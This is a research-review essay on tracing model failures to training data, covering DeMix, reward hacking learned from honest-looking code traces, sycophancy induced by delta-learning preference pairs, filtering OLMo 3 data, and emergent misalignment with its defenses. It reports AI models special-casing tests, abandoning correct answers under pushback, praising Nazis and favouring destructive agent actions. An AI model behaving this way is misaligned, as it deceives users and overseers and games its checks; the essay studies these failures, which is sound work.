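
Deng and colleagues expect three kinds of example to have different patterns of influence. The model fits a mislabelled example badly, and the example's label conflicts with those of similar validation items, so it should have clearly negative influence on those items and almost none on others. The model also fits a correctly labelled example badly when it comes from a small group that breaks a shortcut. But it fits validation items from that group badly too, and their labels agree with the example's, so the example should have large positive influence on the group and little on other items. The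 third kind has a feature error, which is a fault in the input, such as a census record whose sex and relationship status contradict each other. It should have erratic influence on items near the boundary between classes and almost none on the rest.

The case study uses Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. High-earning women are a small group in the data, and two training records from this group strongly supported the correct prediction for another high-earning woman in the validation set.

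Keeping the whole vector is especially useful when some validation labels are wrong. Methods that add up an example's influence over the validation set usually assume the set is clean, as *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) states. Suppose ten validation items closely resemble a training example (with the similarity factor set to 1), two of the ten have wrong labels, and the model always gives the right label a probability of 0.8.

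If the training example is mislabelled, its influence is −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 on each of the eight correct items and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on each of the two wrong ones. If the training example is correct, its influence is 0.04 on each of the eight and −0.16 on each of the two. The total is zero in both cases, but they are easy to tell apart by the influences on individual items.

### Learning the patterns from injected errors

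DeMix trains a classifier to recognize the patterns. Earlier, *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) similarly trained a detector on one image dataset with deliberately wrong labels, then used it to find label errors in others.

Deng and colleagues start with data they assume is clean and corrupt part of it by flipping labels and garbling inputs. They also create spurious correlations by changing the sizes of groups until about 90% of the examples follow the correlation and 10% break it. They then train a model on the result and compute the influence vectors. Because they know what they changed, they can label each vector with its faults. The classifier learns from 50,000 labelled vectors per dataset to predict separately whether an example has a wrong label, whether its input is corrupted, and whether it belongs to an underrepresented group. An example can have several faults at once.

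The classifier is a Set Transformer, a network whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. As described, it receives only the numbers in the vector, without the features or labels of the validation items. It can learn that a few large positive values among many near zero suggest a minority example, but it has no information about whether those values belong to items from the same group.

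Influence vectors also depend on the validation set and the model. DeMix therefore computes vectors for each training example from ten random subsets of the validation data. An extra term in the training objective brings the classifier's internal representations of these vectors together and pushes apart the representations of examples with different faults. For most tasks, DeMix also computes the vectors with three different models and penalizes differences between the resulting representations.

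The extra terms made the classifier more robust to a change in model type. Deng and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that have the fault and the share of examples with the fault that it flags (100 is perfect). When they applied the classifier for Adult to vectors from a new type of model, its F1 score fell from 87.2 to 86.1 with the extra terms and from 85.3 to 81.8 without them.

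### Results on injected and natural errors

The main tests of DeMix covered 11 tasks: six with tabular data, three with recommendations and two with preference pairs for language models. DeMix improved the F1 score by 22.61% on average over existing methods. It also led to better repairs. Corrupting half of the Adult dataset lowered the model's accuracy from 85.8% to 75.3%. Repairs guided by DeMix raised it to 84.9%, compared with 79.3% for the best alternative.

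The table compares F1 scores for DeMix and a method the researchers assembled from earlier work. The assembled method selects harmful examples by their total influence, clusters their vectors, and names each cluster by its resemblance to vectors from injected errors.

| Test | DeMix | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural label errors in CIFAR-10N | 87.95 | 85.31 |
| Natural minority examples in CelebA | 71.82 | 55.97 |
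| Injected errors in MovieLens (film ratings) | 82.1 | 60.3 |
| Adult examples with several injected errors | 47.85 | 36.39 |
| UltraFeedback examples with several injected errors | 19.03 | 16.09 |

CIFAR-10N contains labelling mistakes that people made on CIFAR-10 images. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender, and the minority examples include blond men. DeMix was only slightly better than clustering at finding the human mistakes, but much better at finding the minority examples.

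Each of these natural tests scored only one type of fault, so neither measured how often DeMix confuses a wrong label with a correct label on a minority example. Deng and colleagues knew of no real dataset that contains several types of fault and records which examples have which. The evidence that DeMix can tell the types apart therefore comes from injected errors.

The evidence for language models is weak. The experiment used DPO to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs. Repairs guided by DeMix raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 24.4% to 26.0%. The standard deviation over five runs was about 3 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

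Deng and colleagues blame this on inaccurate influence estimates in large models. They mention that researchers often compute influence from a language model's final layer alone, which may add to the problem. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of an image model to save time, their estimates completely failed to detect memorized examples.

### Errors shared by training and validation data

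The injected errors give DeMix a standard of correctness that influence scores lack. But that standard is only as good as the labels in the original data, and it covers only the kinds of error that the researchers chose to inject. When DeMix classifies an example in new data as a label error, the example's influence resembles that of an example with a randomly flipped label.

Deng and colleagues motivate their method with a harder case, in which a faulty procedure consistently mislabels a whole subgroup. They also note that validation data often contain the same systematic errors as training data. Their experiments do not test this combination because, although they put errors into the validation data too, the label errors were random. In a further test, the supposedly clean data already contained 30% random errors, and DeMix's F1 score dropped by only 2.15%. This is encouraging, but random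 errors can leave the patterns easy to recognize, as the example with ten validation items shows.

Consistent label errors may not have a distinctive pattern of influence. Suppose a fault in the records gives the wrong label to every member of a small group, in both the training and the validation data. The members' labels agree with one another but conflict with the rule that the model has learned from everyone else. Under the formula for logistic regression, these examples have the same influence vectors as a correctly labelled minority group with the same recorded data. DeMix would probably report an underrepresented group. The usual repair, giving such examples more weight, would teach the model the error more strongly. If the mislabelled group were large, the model would learn the wrong labels and the examples would look normal.

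The name "spurious correlation" can also mislead, because the DeMix paper uses it in connection with two different groups of examples. The introduction describes the majority examples, which teach the shortcut and so help with items that fit it and harm those that break it. The formal definition and the experiments concern the minority examples, which have correct labels and work against the shortcut. Finding minority examples is a useful hint that a model may have generalized badly from correct data, but this is possible only if the training data contain them. The original CoinRun training levels contained none, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

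DeMix also cannot report a fault outside its three types. The correlations injected into preference pairs involved features such as length, formatting and emoji. Suppose annotators mostly chose longer answers. DeMix could flag the few pairs in which the shorter answer won, but this would not show whether the other labels were wrong. The longer answers might have been better in most of the pairs collected, in which case the data need more variety. If the annotators were instead biased towards length, many labels need swapping.

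A developer could settle such cases by getting trusted labels for a few validation items from each group that DeMix flags. Replacing an item's recorded label with the opposite one changes the sign of yⱼ and of the item's entry in the influence vector. If the labels in a suspicious group are wrong, correcting some of its validation labels therefore turns the group's positive entries for those items negative, whereas if the labels are right, the entries stay the same.

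There is some evidence that trusted labels help detect errors that all change labels in the same direction. Jørgensen and colleagues also tested their scores, which measure influence on misclassified test images, on chest X-rays after changing 20% of the positive labels for one lung condition to negative. The mislabelled images tended to have higher scores than the others, even though the researchers used only the model's last layer to calculate them.

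## Failures that arise when no label is wrong

Checking labels against a trusted standard can also show that the labels were right. Attribution methods will still rank every example, because some examples always promote a behaviour more than others. Three experiments on language models show how data that passes this check can cause a failure, and what happens when researchers try to remove the failure by filtering examples or reversing labels.

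### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to teach a model to cheat using only examples in which it did not. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and the task was to write short programs. Each prompt included a few test cases, one of which was incorrect, so a program could pass them all only by treating that input as a special case. The researchers called such special-casing a hack.

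To make the data, the researchers first gave GPT-4o-mini a standing instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, or it would get no reward. With this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only those that a second language model judged not to be hacks. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts, so that each example paired an ordinary request with an honest program, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result. The final dataset had only 146 examples, few enough to check by hand, and one of the researchers found and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

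On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. Leaving the instruction in the training prompts lowered the rate. Training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with it. One reader objected that this comparison is uneven, because a model that sees the instruction during training may learn to hack only when told to.

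The two versions of the training use different prompts, but their answers are equally honest. Neither a removal test nor a relabelling test would isolate the difference in prompts. Restoring the prompt that produced the answer is a more natural fix.

The researchers blame the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of these reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one trace, the model considered adding a condition to get around an incorrect test, then wrote the correct function. On this view, the training reinforced thinking about hacks even though every final answer was honest.

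Experiments with other models partly support this. Data from GPT-4o-mini raised hacking in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, it lowered the rate, but by less than training with the instruction did. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though nothing in the text seems related to it, is usually strongest when both started from the same model. If it were the whole explanation, the data should have had little effect on these other models. Something in the readable text therefore seems to matter, although the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where a hidden signal may have added to it.

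One reader suggested a selection effect as another explanation. On problems where hacking is awkward, talking about a hack may be the most hack-like thing a model can do, so a filter that drops the actual hacks could leave data that leans towards hacking overall. The researchers replied that sampling ten answers per problem had kept many of the problems on which the model often hacked. Most of the traces also look harmless, since programmers should normally want to pass tests. The researchers drew ten traces at random and considered two suspicious and one borderline.

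The most direct experiment would be to train on the programs without the reasoning, or with the reasoning rewritten to leave out the tests. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it, so the reasoning remains a plausible but unproven cause.

The labels were also perfect only as answers to whether a program special-cased the tests. One of the ten sampled programs is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already sorted. This is an ordinary bug, not special-casing, and it probably did not affect the result. If the intended label also covers the reasoning, as it might have in Anthropic's experiment with ethical transcripts, some of the 146 labels were wrong. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* does not present the mechanism as a cause of reward hacking in today's leading models,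 and the researchers think it almost certainly isn't one.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

A careful reader could find hints in the programming data, but in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour with no visible source in the data. They asked models factual multiple-choice questions and then objected to the correct answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed. They counted a model as sycophantic if it switched to a wrong answer, and averaged the results over 11 objections and 1,000 questions that all the models had answered correctly at first.

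The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for conversations that could have taught the model to give in. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. In those, the user typically asked the model to add something it had missed, and both responses added it.

They also had a language model rate how far each response in the dataset agreed with the user, without knowing which response was chosen. Chosen responses agreed slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when exactly one endorsed a true premise. By this measure, the labels mostly reward agreement when the user is right. Some labels are still flawed, since responses that endorsed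 a false premise were sometimes chosen, and Goodfire found pairs in this dataset that reward flattery.

The likely source is how Ai2 built the pairs. For 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, nobody compared the two responses. Ai2 assumed that a large model's answer would be better than a very small model's, so it always used Qwen3-32B's response as the chosen one and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected one, a method called delta learning. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset.

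A short calculation shows how a difference between the two teachers can pass to the student. Suppose that a pair contains responses y₁ and y₂, one from the chosen teacher, C, and one from the rejected teacher, R, in an unknown order. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the teachers write response y. Then the probability that y₁ came from C is

p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) p_R(y₁)] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with r(y) = ln[p_C(y) / p_R(y)].

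DPO assumes that preferences follow a formula of exactly this form, where r is the reward for a response. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore the log of how many times more likely C is than R to write the response. This reward reflects every difference between the teachers, including those unrelated to quality.

In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. If the student applies the same reward to conversations in which a user objects, the reward is ln(13.6/0.6) ≈ 3.1 for giving in and ln(86.4/99.4) ≈ −0.1 for standing firm. No such conversation has to appear in the data for this to happen. The labels determine the reward only for the training prompts, and the student extends it to other conversations.

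To test this account, Blank and colleagues used nine teacher models to generate new responses to the same prompts and trained 15 more students. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But the pairs of teachers with the most extreme ratios all include Qwen3-0.6B, which is also much less capable than the models it was paired with. Without those pairs, the log ratio explains only about a fifth of the variation in the published rates.

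The choice of teachers clearly affects the student's sycophancy, but the teachers' own sycophancy rates don't fully explain the effect. In the OLMo 2 family, the larger model is less sycophantic than the smaller one. The student's sycophancy rate stayed about where it started, at 11.9%, when the larger model wrote the chosen responses, and rose to 17.9% when the smaller model wrote them instead. This comparison favors the teachers' sycophancy over their capability as the explanation. But when Qwen3-14B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-4B wrote the rejected ones, the student's rate doubled to 24.5%, even though Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B.

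### Why reversing correct labels worked

Blank and colleagues then tried to filter out the cause. They ranked the pairs with the same kind of probe that had worked on harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. They also tried logit-linear selection, which looks for pairs that push a model towards a behaviour described in a written instruction. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs produced at most 3 percentage points more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones.

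The student initially gave in 12% of the time. Training on the original delta-learning labels raised this to 35% (38% in the paper's appendix), while training on the reversed labels, with Qwen3-0.6B's responses as the chosen ones, lowered it to 0.6%.

Judged by response quality, the dataset's standard, the original labels were generally right and the reversed ones generally wrong, but a developer who saw only this relabelling test might conclude that the original labels were wrong. Reversal worked because it trained the student to resemble the teacher that rarely gave in. It also lowered the student's accuracy on the questions from 57.7% to 39.3%. Part of that drop was due to style. A fifth of the student's answers contained no recognisable choice, mostly because it had picked up the small model's wordiness and ran out of space.

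The 0.6% figure also overstates how broadly the fix worked, because none of the 11 objections proposed a different answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, the student with reversed labels still gave in 82% of the time.

A better repair is to keep the labels and change which models write the responses. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, which could be done by letting a judge pick from a large pool of models. Ai2 made another 125,000 of the pairs in roughly that way, and training on those alone gave a sycophancy rate of 21%. For Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model whose preference data all came from a judged pool, DPO slightly lowered sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the responses with delta-learning ones, sycophancy more than doubled.

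### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

DPO comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. Rosser and Lee (2026), who wrote the post on disappointing data filtering mentioned earlier, studied seven habits that appear in OLMo 3 at the stage before DPO. The model uses bold text, presents both sides of an issue, refers to ethical frameworks, leans liberal, favours the Chinese government's positions, tells users that their feelings are valid, and refuses harmful requests. None is plainly an error, and developers might want to keep several.

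To make repeated retraining practical, they used about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original data, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They scored every example for each habit using a language-model judge, a probe, a comparison of activations, and EK-FAC. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random.

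For every habit except refusal, the rankings did little or no better than chance. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. One probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly and the model had hardly become an assistant.

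Rosser and Lee also trained models on coding problems alone. All the habits except refusal still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker. When the coding data also included the 25% of examples ranked highest for refusal, refusal came back. Removal and addition gave consistent results, so particular examples probably taught the model to refuse.

Bold text allowed an even simpler test, because its cause should be visible in the training data. The researchers stripped the bold markers from that data, but the retrained model used bold in just as many answers. One reader disputed this after a quick replication, in which removing bold from the right documents did reduce the model's use of it. The reader also found that the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. If 69% is closer to the truth, fine-tuning had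 a much smaller effect than the original experiment suggested.

Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could find a cause at all by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Only the advice produces emergent misalignment. They removed 6,000 examples according to each ranking and retrained the model.

| Examples removed | Risky advice among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
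|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Ranked by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Ranked by activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Ranked by probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Ranked by language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| All the risky advice | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe did well, but EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, which sampling error alone could explain with 800 answers per model. EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than the activation ranking did but left twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples a method removes does not fully predict how much misalignment remains.

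This control test was much easier than the real task because half of the data was bad, a reader could recognise the bad data by its content, and the researchers removed half of the dataset instead of 10% or 25%. A judge that can spot reckless financial advice may not be able to tell which coding solutions encourage a model to present both sides of an argument. The test shows that some of the methods can find an obvious cause. This makes the failures on other habits more informative, but it doesn't settle what they mean.

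### How to read a null result

If removing the top-ranked examples doesn't change the behaviour, the cause may be spread across many examples or lie in an earlier training stage. The estimator may also have ranked the wrong examples highest, or the learner may tend so strongly towards the behaviour that almost any data would bring it out. Each explanation calls for a different follow-up.

The best test for a diffuse cause is to change something about all the examples at once. Blank and colleagues did this by replacing the teachers and keeping the prompts. Students trained from the same starting model had sycophancy rates from 0.2% to 38%, depending on the teacher, so the cause must have been in the responses even though filtering could not isolate it.

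Blank and colleagues' experiment with random subsets is weaker evidence. Training on 10,000 delta-learning pairs gave 14% sycophancy, 50,000 gave 27%, and 75,000 gave 31%, about the same as the released DPO model. They take this gradual rise as a sign of a diffuse cause. But a random tenth of the data also contains about a tenth of any concentrated cause, so one would expect a gradual rise in either case.

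The subset results explain why removing 60,000 pairs was unlikely to help if the cause was diffuse. Even if all of them had come from the delta-learning data, 65,000 delta-learning pairs would have remained, enough to produce a rate of nearly 30%.

The cause of an unintended behavior can be spread across many examples and survive strict filtering of the text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models that learned from a teacher model's paraphrases and picked up its preference for a particular animal, even after keyword filters and two language-model judges had screened the text. The effect was strong for only two of the five traits tested, and no human checked that the paraphrases were faithful, so subtle hints may have remained.

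To rule out a weak estimator, researchers need a positive control that resembles the suspected cause. Blank and colleagues had one for logit-linear selection, which found pairs that increased sycophancy in Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset not built by delta learning. A weakness in the method therefore probably doesn't fully explain its failure on the delta-learning data. They report no similar control for the probe on sycophancy. The probe worked for harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but that doesn't show that it works for sycophancy.

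Chance variation between training runs can hide a real effect or create a false one. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers trained students on 1,200 records of a teacher agent's actions, after filtering out destructive ones. A language-model auditor found one record that the filter had missed. Removing it did not reduce the students' preference for destructive actions, which averaged 41.8% over three random seeds, up from 35.5%. For one seed, the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Deleting one destructive example is very unlikely to have caused that increase, which mostly reflects variation between training runs. Rosser and Lee used only 100 questions per habit, so they could also have missed small effects.

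Researchers can test for a tendency of the learner by giving the same data to different models. According to *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, severely damaged the safety of Qwen2.5 but caused no obvious loss in Llama 3. Removing the 20% of examples that seemed most likely to weaken safety still helped. The learner may therefore contribute a lot to a failure even when a removal test succeeds, and a failed test isn't proof that it does.

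Blank and colleagues also varied the learner's training objective. Training it to imitate the chosen responses, without the rejected ones, raised sycophancy from 12% to only 21%. Six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO did. The same responses thus have a much larger effect when the objective rewards the difference between them.

Rosser and Lee think most of the habits they studied probably came from mid-training, the stage before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's mid-training data contains many worked solutions and assistant-style answers, including a dataset that Ai2 later reused for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might then make the model act as an assistant more consistently, and so show the habits it had already learned for that role. This would explain why coding problems alone were enough to bring them out.

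They tested the idea by starting from the model before mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but less well than they expected. They also cut off the fully fine-tuned model's answers just before a habit appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the same habits. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so fine-tuning probably taught those two. Yet filtering removed only refusal, which suggests that the training signal for validating feelings was either more diffuse or harder for the methods to detect.

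### Whether sycophancy starts before preference training

Another possible reason why filtering preference data does not remove sycophancy is that the sycophancy began earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. The table shows scores on three tests before and after preference training. In the first test, the model answers a medical or mathematical question correctly and then faces increasingly forceful objections. The second measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and the third measures how far the model protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

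| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. That percentage somewhat overstates the earlier sycophancy, because a model that ignored the user's opinions would still score about 50% on the second test. Counting only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 had about 83% of its later score before DPO. Still, the table is good evidence that these models were sycophantic before preference training.

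For OLMo 3, the increase of 3 points in the first test seems to conflict with Blank and colleagues' increase of 19. The likely reason is that the objections differed in strength. Blank and colleagues' main results use objections that offer no alternative answer. When they repeated the test with objections that named a wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. DPO could hardly have raised that rate, but it made the model give in far more often to milder objections. The two studies also agree on Tülu 3, which became less likely to abandon correct answers after its original DPO training.

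The evidence therefore strongly supports an earlier cause for sycophancy in general, but only weakly supports one for the increase that Blank and colleagues tried to filter out. All their students started from the same fine-tuned model, so that model's earlier training cannot explain why some ended up at 0.2% and others at 38%. It may explain why so little was needed to produce the increase, since the model could already produce sycophantic answers.

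Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They built a probe for sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the examples matched it. Supervised fine-tuning data and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from supervised fine-tuning.

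These scores are less convincing as evidence about causes, and Yang and colleagues do not treat them as proof. DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses. The chosen responses scored higher on average in all three families, but comparing the average score and number of examples ignores that difference. The highest-scoring examples also tended to contain cheerful words and named people, so the probe may partly be measuring tone. Removing the highest-scoring datasets and retraining would be a more informative test, but Yang and colleagues did not retrain any models. Even if such a test succeeded, preferences might still be part of the cause, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other models that had already had preference training.

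Human preferences favour agreement less than many researchers have assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far responses in three sets of human judgments agreed with the user. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more exceeded the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries.

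Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims, so many of the labels were right, but some were probably wrong. When users made unfounded moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could learn that agreement itself earns reward, even if agreement was rewarded for good reasons. That would be unintended generalization from correct labels, although they did not train a model to test it.

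## Failures that need both wrong labels and a tendency of the learner

Wrong labels and the learner's own tendencies can combine to produce a failure that neither would produce alone. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, each with a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect.

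The resulting behaviour goes far beyond the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were trained only to write insecure code without warning the user, and then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

The wrong labels are necessary for the misalignment in these experiments. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on medical, legal or security advice. At most 0.42% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on good advice, compared with 17% to 35% after training on subtly harmful advice on the same subjects.

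But the labels alone don't determine how far the bad behaviour spreads. A model that gave bad legal advice but behaved well otherwise would fit the same data just as well, so the spread also depends on the learner, as it did with OpenAI's goblin metaphors. Classification by generalization would count emergent misalignment as a label error, because the feedback on the training data was bad. This classification is useful to a developer who can correct the data, but it doesn't explain why training on bad legal advice should change what a model says about history or politics.

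### Two repairs that each remove the whole failure

Suppose a developer trains four models, one for each combination of wrong or corrected labels with learner A or B. The failure rates in this table are invented.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 40% | 0% |
| Corrected labels | 0% | 0% |

With learner A and the wrong labels, the failure rate is 40%. Correcting the labels alone lowers it to 0%, as does switching to learner B alone. Each change removes all 40 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 80 points, twice the size of the failure. The failure can't be attributed to just the labels or just the learner, because it occurs only when both the wrong labels and learner A are present.

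A failure that needs both wrong labels and a tendency of the learner is the reverse of overdetermination. If it takes both Suzy's rock and Billy's to break a bottle, stopping either throw saves the bottle, so each throw can truthfully be blamed for the whole loss.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, at least gives the two faults shares that sum to the total. The calculation starts from corrected labels and learner B, introduces the wrong labels and learner A one at a time, and averages what each adds over the two possible orders. In either order, the first fault adds 0 points and the second adds 40, so each fault's share is 20 points.

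The total is now correct, but the equal split is a convention, not an experimental result. If the developer noticed a third necessary factor, such as the wording of the prompts, the same rule would give each factor 13⅓ points. The labels' share would fall by a third even though the labels had not changed.

Splitting a failure between the labels and the learner is more meaningful when their effects are additive. Suppose the two learners' failure rates were 40% and 25% with wrong labels, and 15% and 0% with corrected ones. Correcting the labels would then remove 25 points with either learner, and switching learners would remove 15 points with either set of labels. Both this example and the previous one fit the objection that most failures are mixtures, but each cause has a separate share only in this one. The four rates are more informative than any split computed from them because they show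 whether the effects are additive.

### Measured rates for three of the four cells

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, come close to running this experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on good or bad security advice and tested it on general questions. They also tried changing the learner by adding a KL penalty to the training objective:

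loss = ordinary loss + λ · D_KL.

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages any change in the predictions, good or bad.

| Misaligned answers to general questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bad security advice | 26.25% | 2.04% |
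| Good security advice | 0.12% | – |

Their main comparison applied the penalty only to bad advice, so the rate for good advice with the penalty is missing. It would presumably be about 0.1%, since the original model's rate was 0.08% and good advice hardly changed it. On that assumption, correcting the labels removes about 26 points of the 26-point failure, and adding the penalty removes about 24. This is close to the pattern in the invented table.

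The Shapley rule would assign about 14 points to the labels and 12 to the learner. But the split depends heavily on which alternative learner the developer chooses, even though the failed model and its training data stay the same. Kaczér and colleagues also tried LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the model's internal activations instead of its predictions, and the misalignment rate was still 24.42%. With LDIFS as learner B and the same assumption about the missing rate, the rule would assign about 25 points to the labels and 1 to the learner.

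The KL penalty stops bad behaviour from spreading, but it also limits how much the model learns of the fine-tuning task itself. It lowered the rate of misaligned answers to security questions, the narrow behaviour, from about 17% to 7%. On algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached at least 30% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty never got above 1%. The penalty's effect therefore shows that the failure depends on how freely the learner can change, but not that the penalty removes a specific tendency to generalize badly.

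Kaczér and colleagues tested a more selective fix, which kept the wrong labels and the objective but added ordinary conversations equal to 5% of the training data. They chose conversations that a misaligned model predicted much less well than an aligned one did. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 1.26% on general questions but stayed at about 18% on security questions. So for this dataset, correcting the labels, changing the objective or adding these conversations would each have removed over 90% of the broad misalignment. Each rate comes from a single training run, but the differences are much too large for that to change the conclusion.

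### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

A developer can also keep every answer and change the request that comes before it. Dubiński and colleagues used three existing datasets that show the effect of this change. The first pairs coding requests with secure code, and the second pairs the same requests with insecure code. The third contains the same insecure code as the second, but the user asks for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Only training on the second dataset produced broad misalignment on standard questions.

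Changing the prompts corrected the labels even though the answers stayed the same, because whether a label is correct depends on the input. Insecure code is the wrong answer to an ordinary request but the right answer to a teacher who asks for it. The unchanged answers therefore don't make this result evidence about the learner.

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to data that a developer cannot easily rewrite. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave every training example an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then tested the model without that instruction. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English at test time.

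For emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from insecure code and from examples of reward hacking, although the models still wrote insecure code when asked for ordinary programs. Few developers would want a model to obey such an instruction, so the labels arguably remain wrong, but the instruction changed how much the model had to learn from them.

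Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model as a whole. This fits the formula for an influence score, which uses the gradient of the loss. That gradient is usually small when a model already gives the recorded answer a high probability, so an expected answer changes the parameters less than an unexpected one.

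Two experiments by Tan and colleagues support this account. In one, a prompt that resembled a successful one but left out the fault in the code did not help, so the meaning of the prompt matters. In the other, they first taught a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations then worked as inoculations for that model, but not for a model that had not learned the associations. Models can therefore learn different things from the same examples and prompts, depending on what they learned before.

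The learner may also contribute when no label is clearly wrong. Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. People don't normally call a taste in music an error, though a developer might not have intended the assistant to have this one. The instruction to be evil reduced this misalignment too, which suggests that the model had associated odd tastes with malice.

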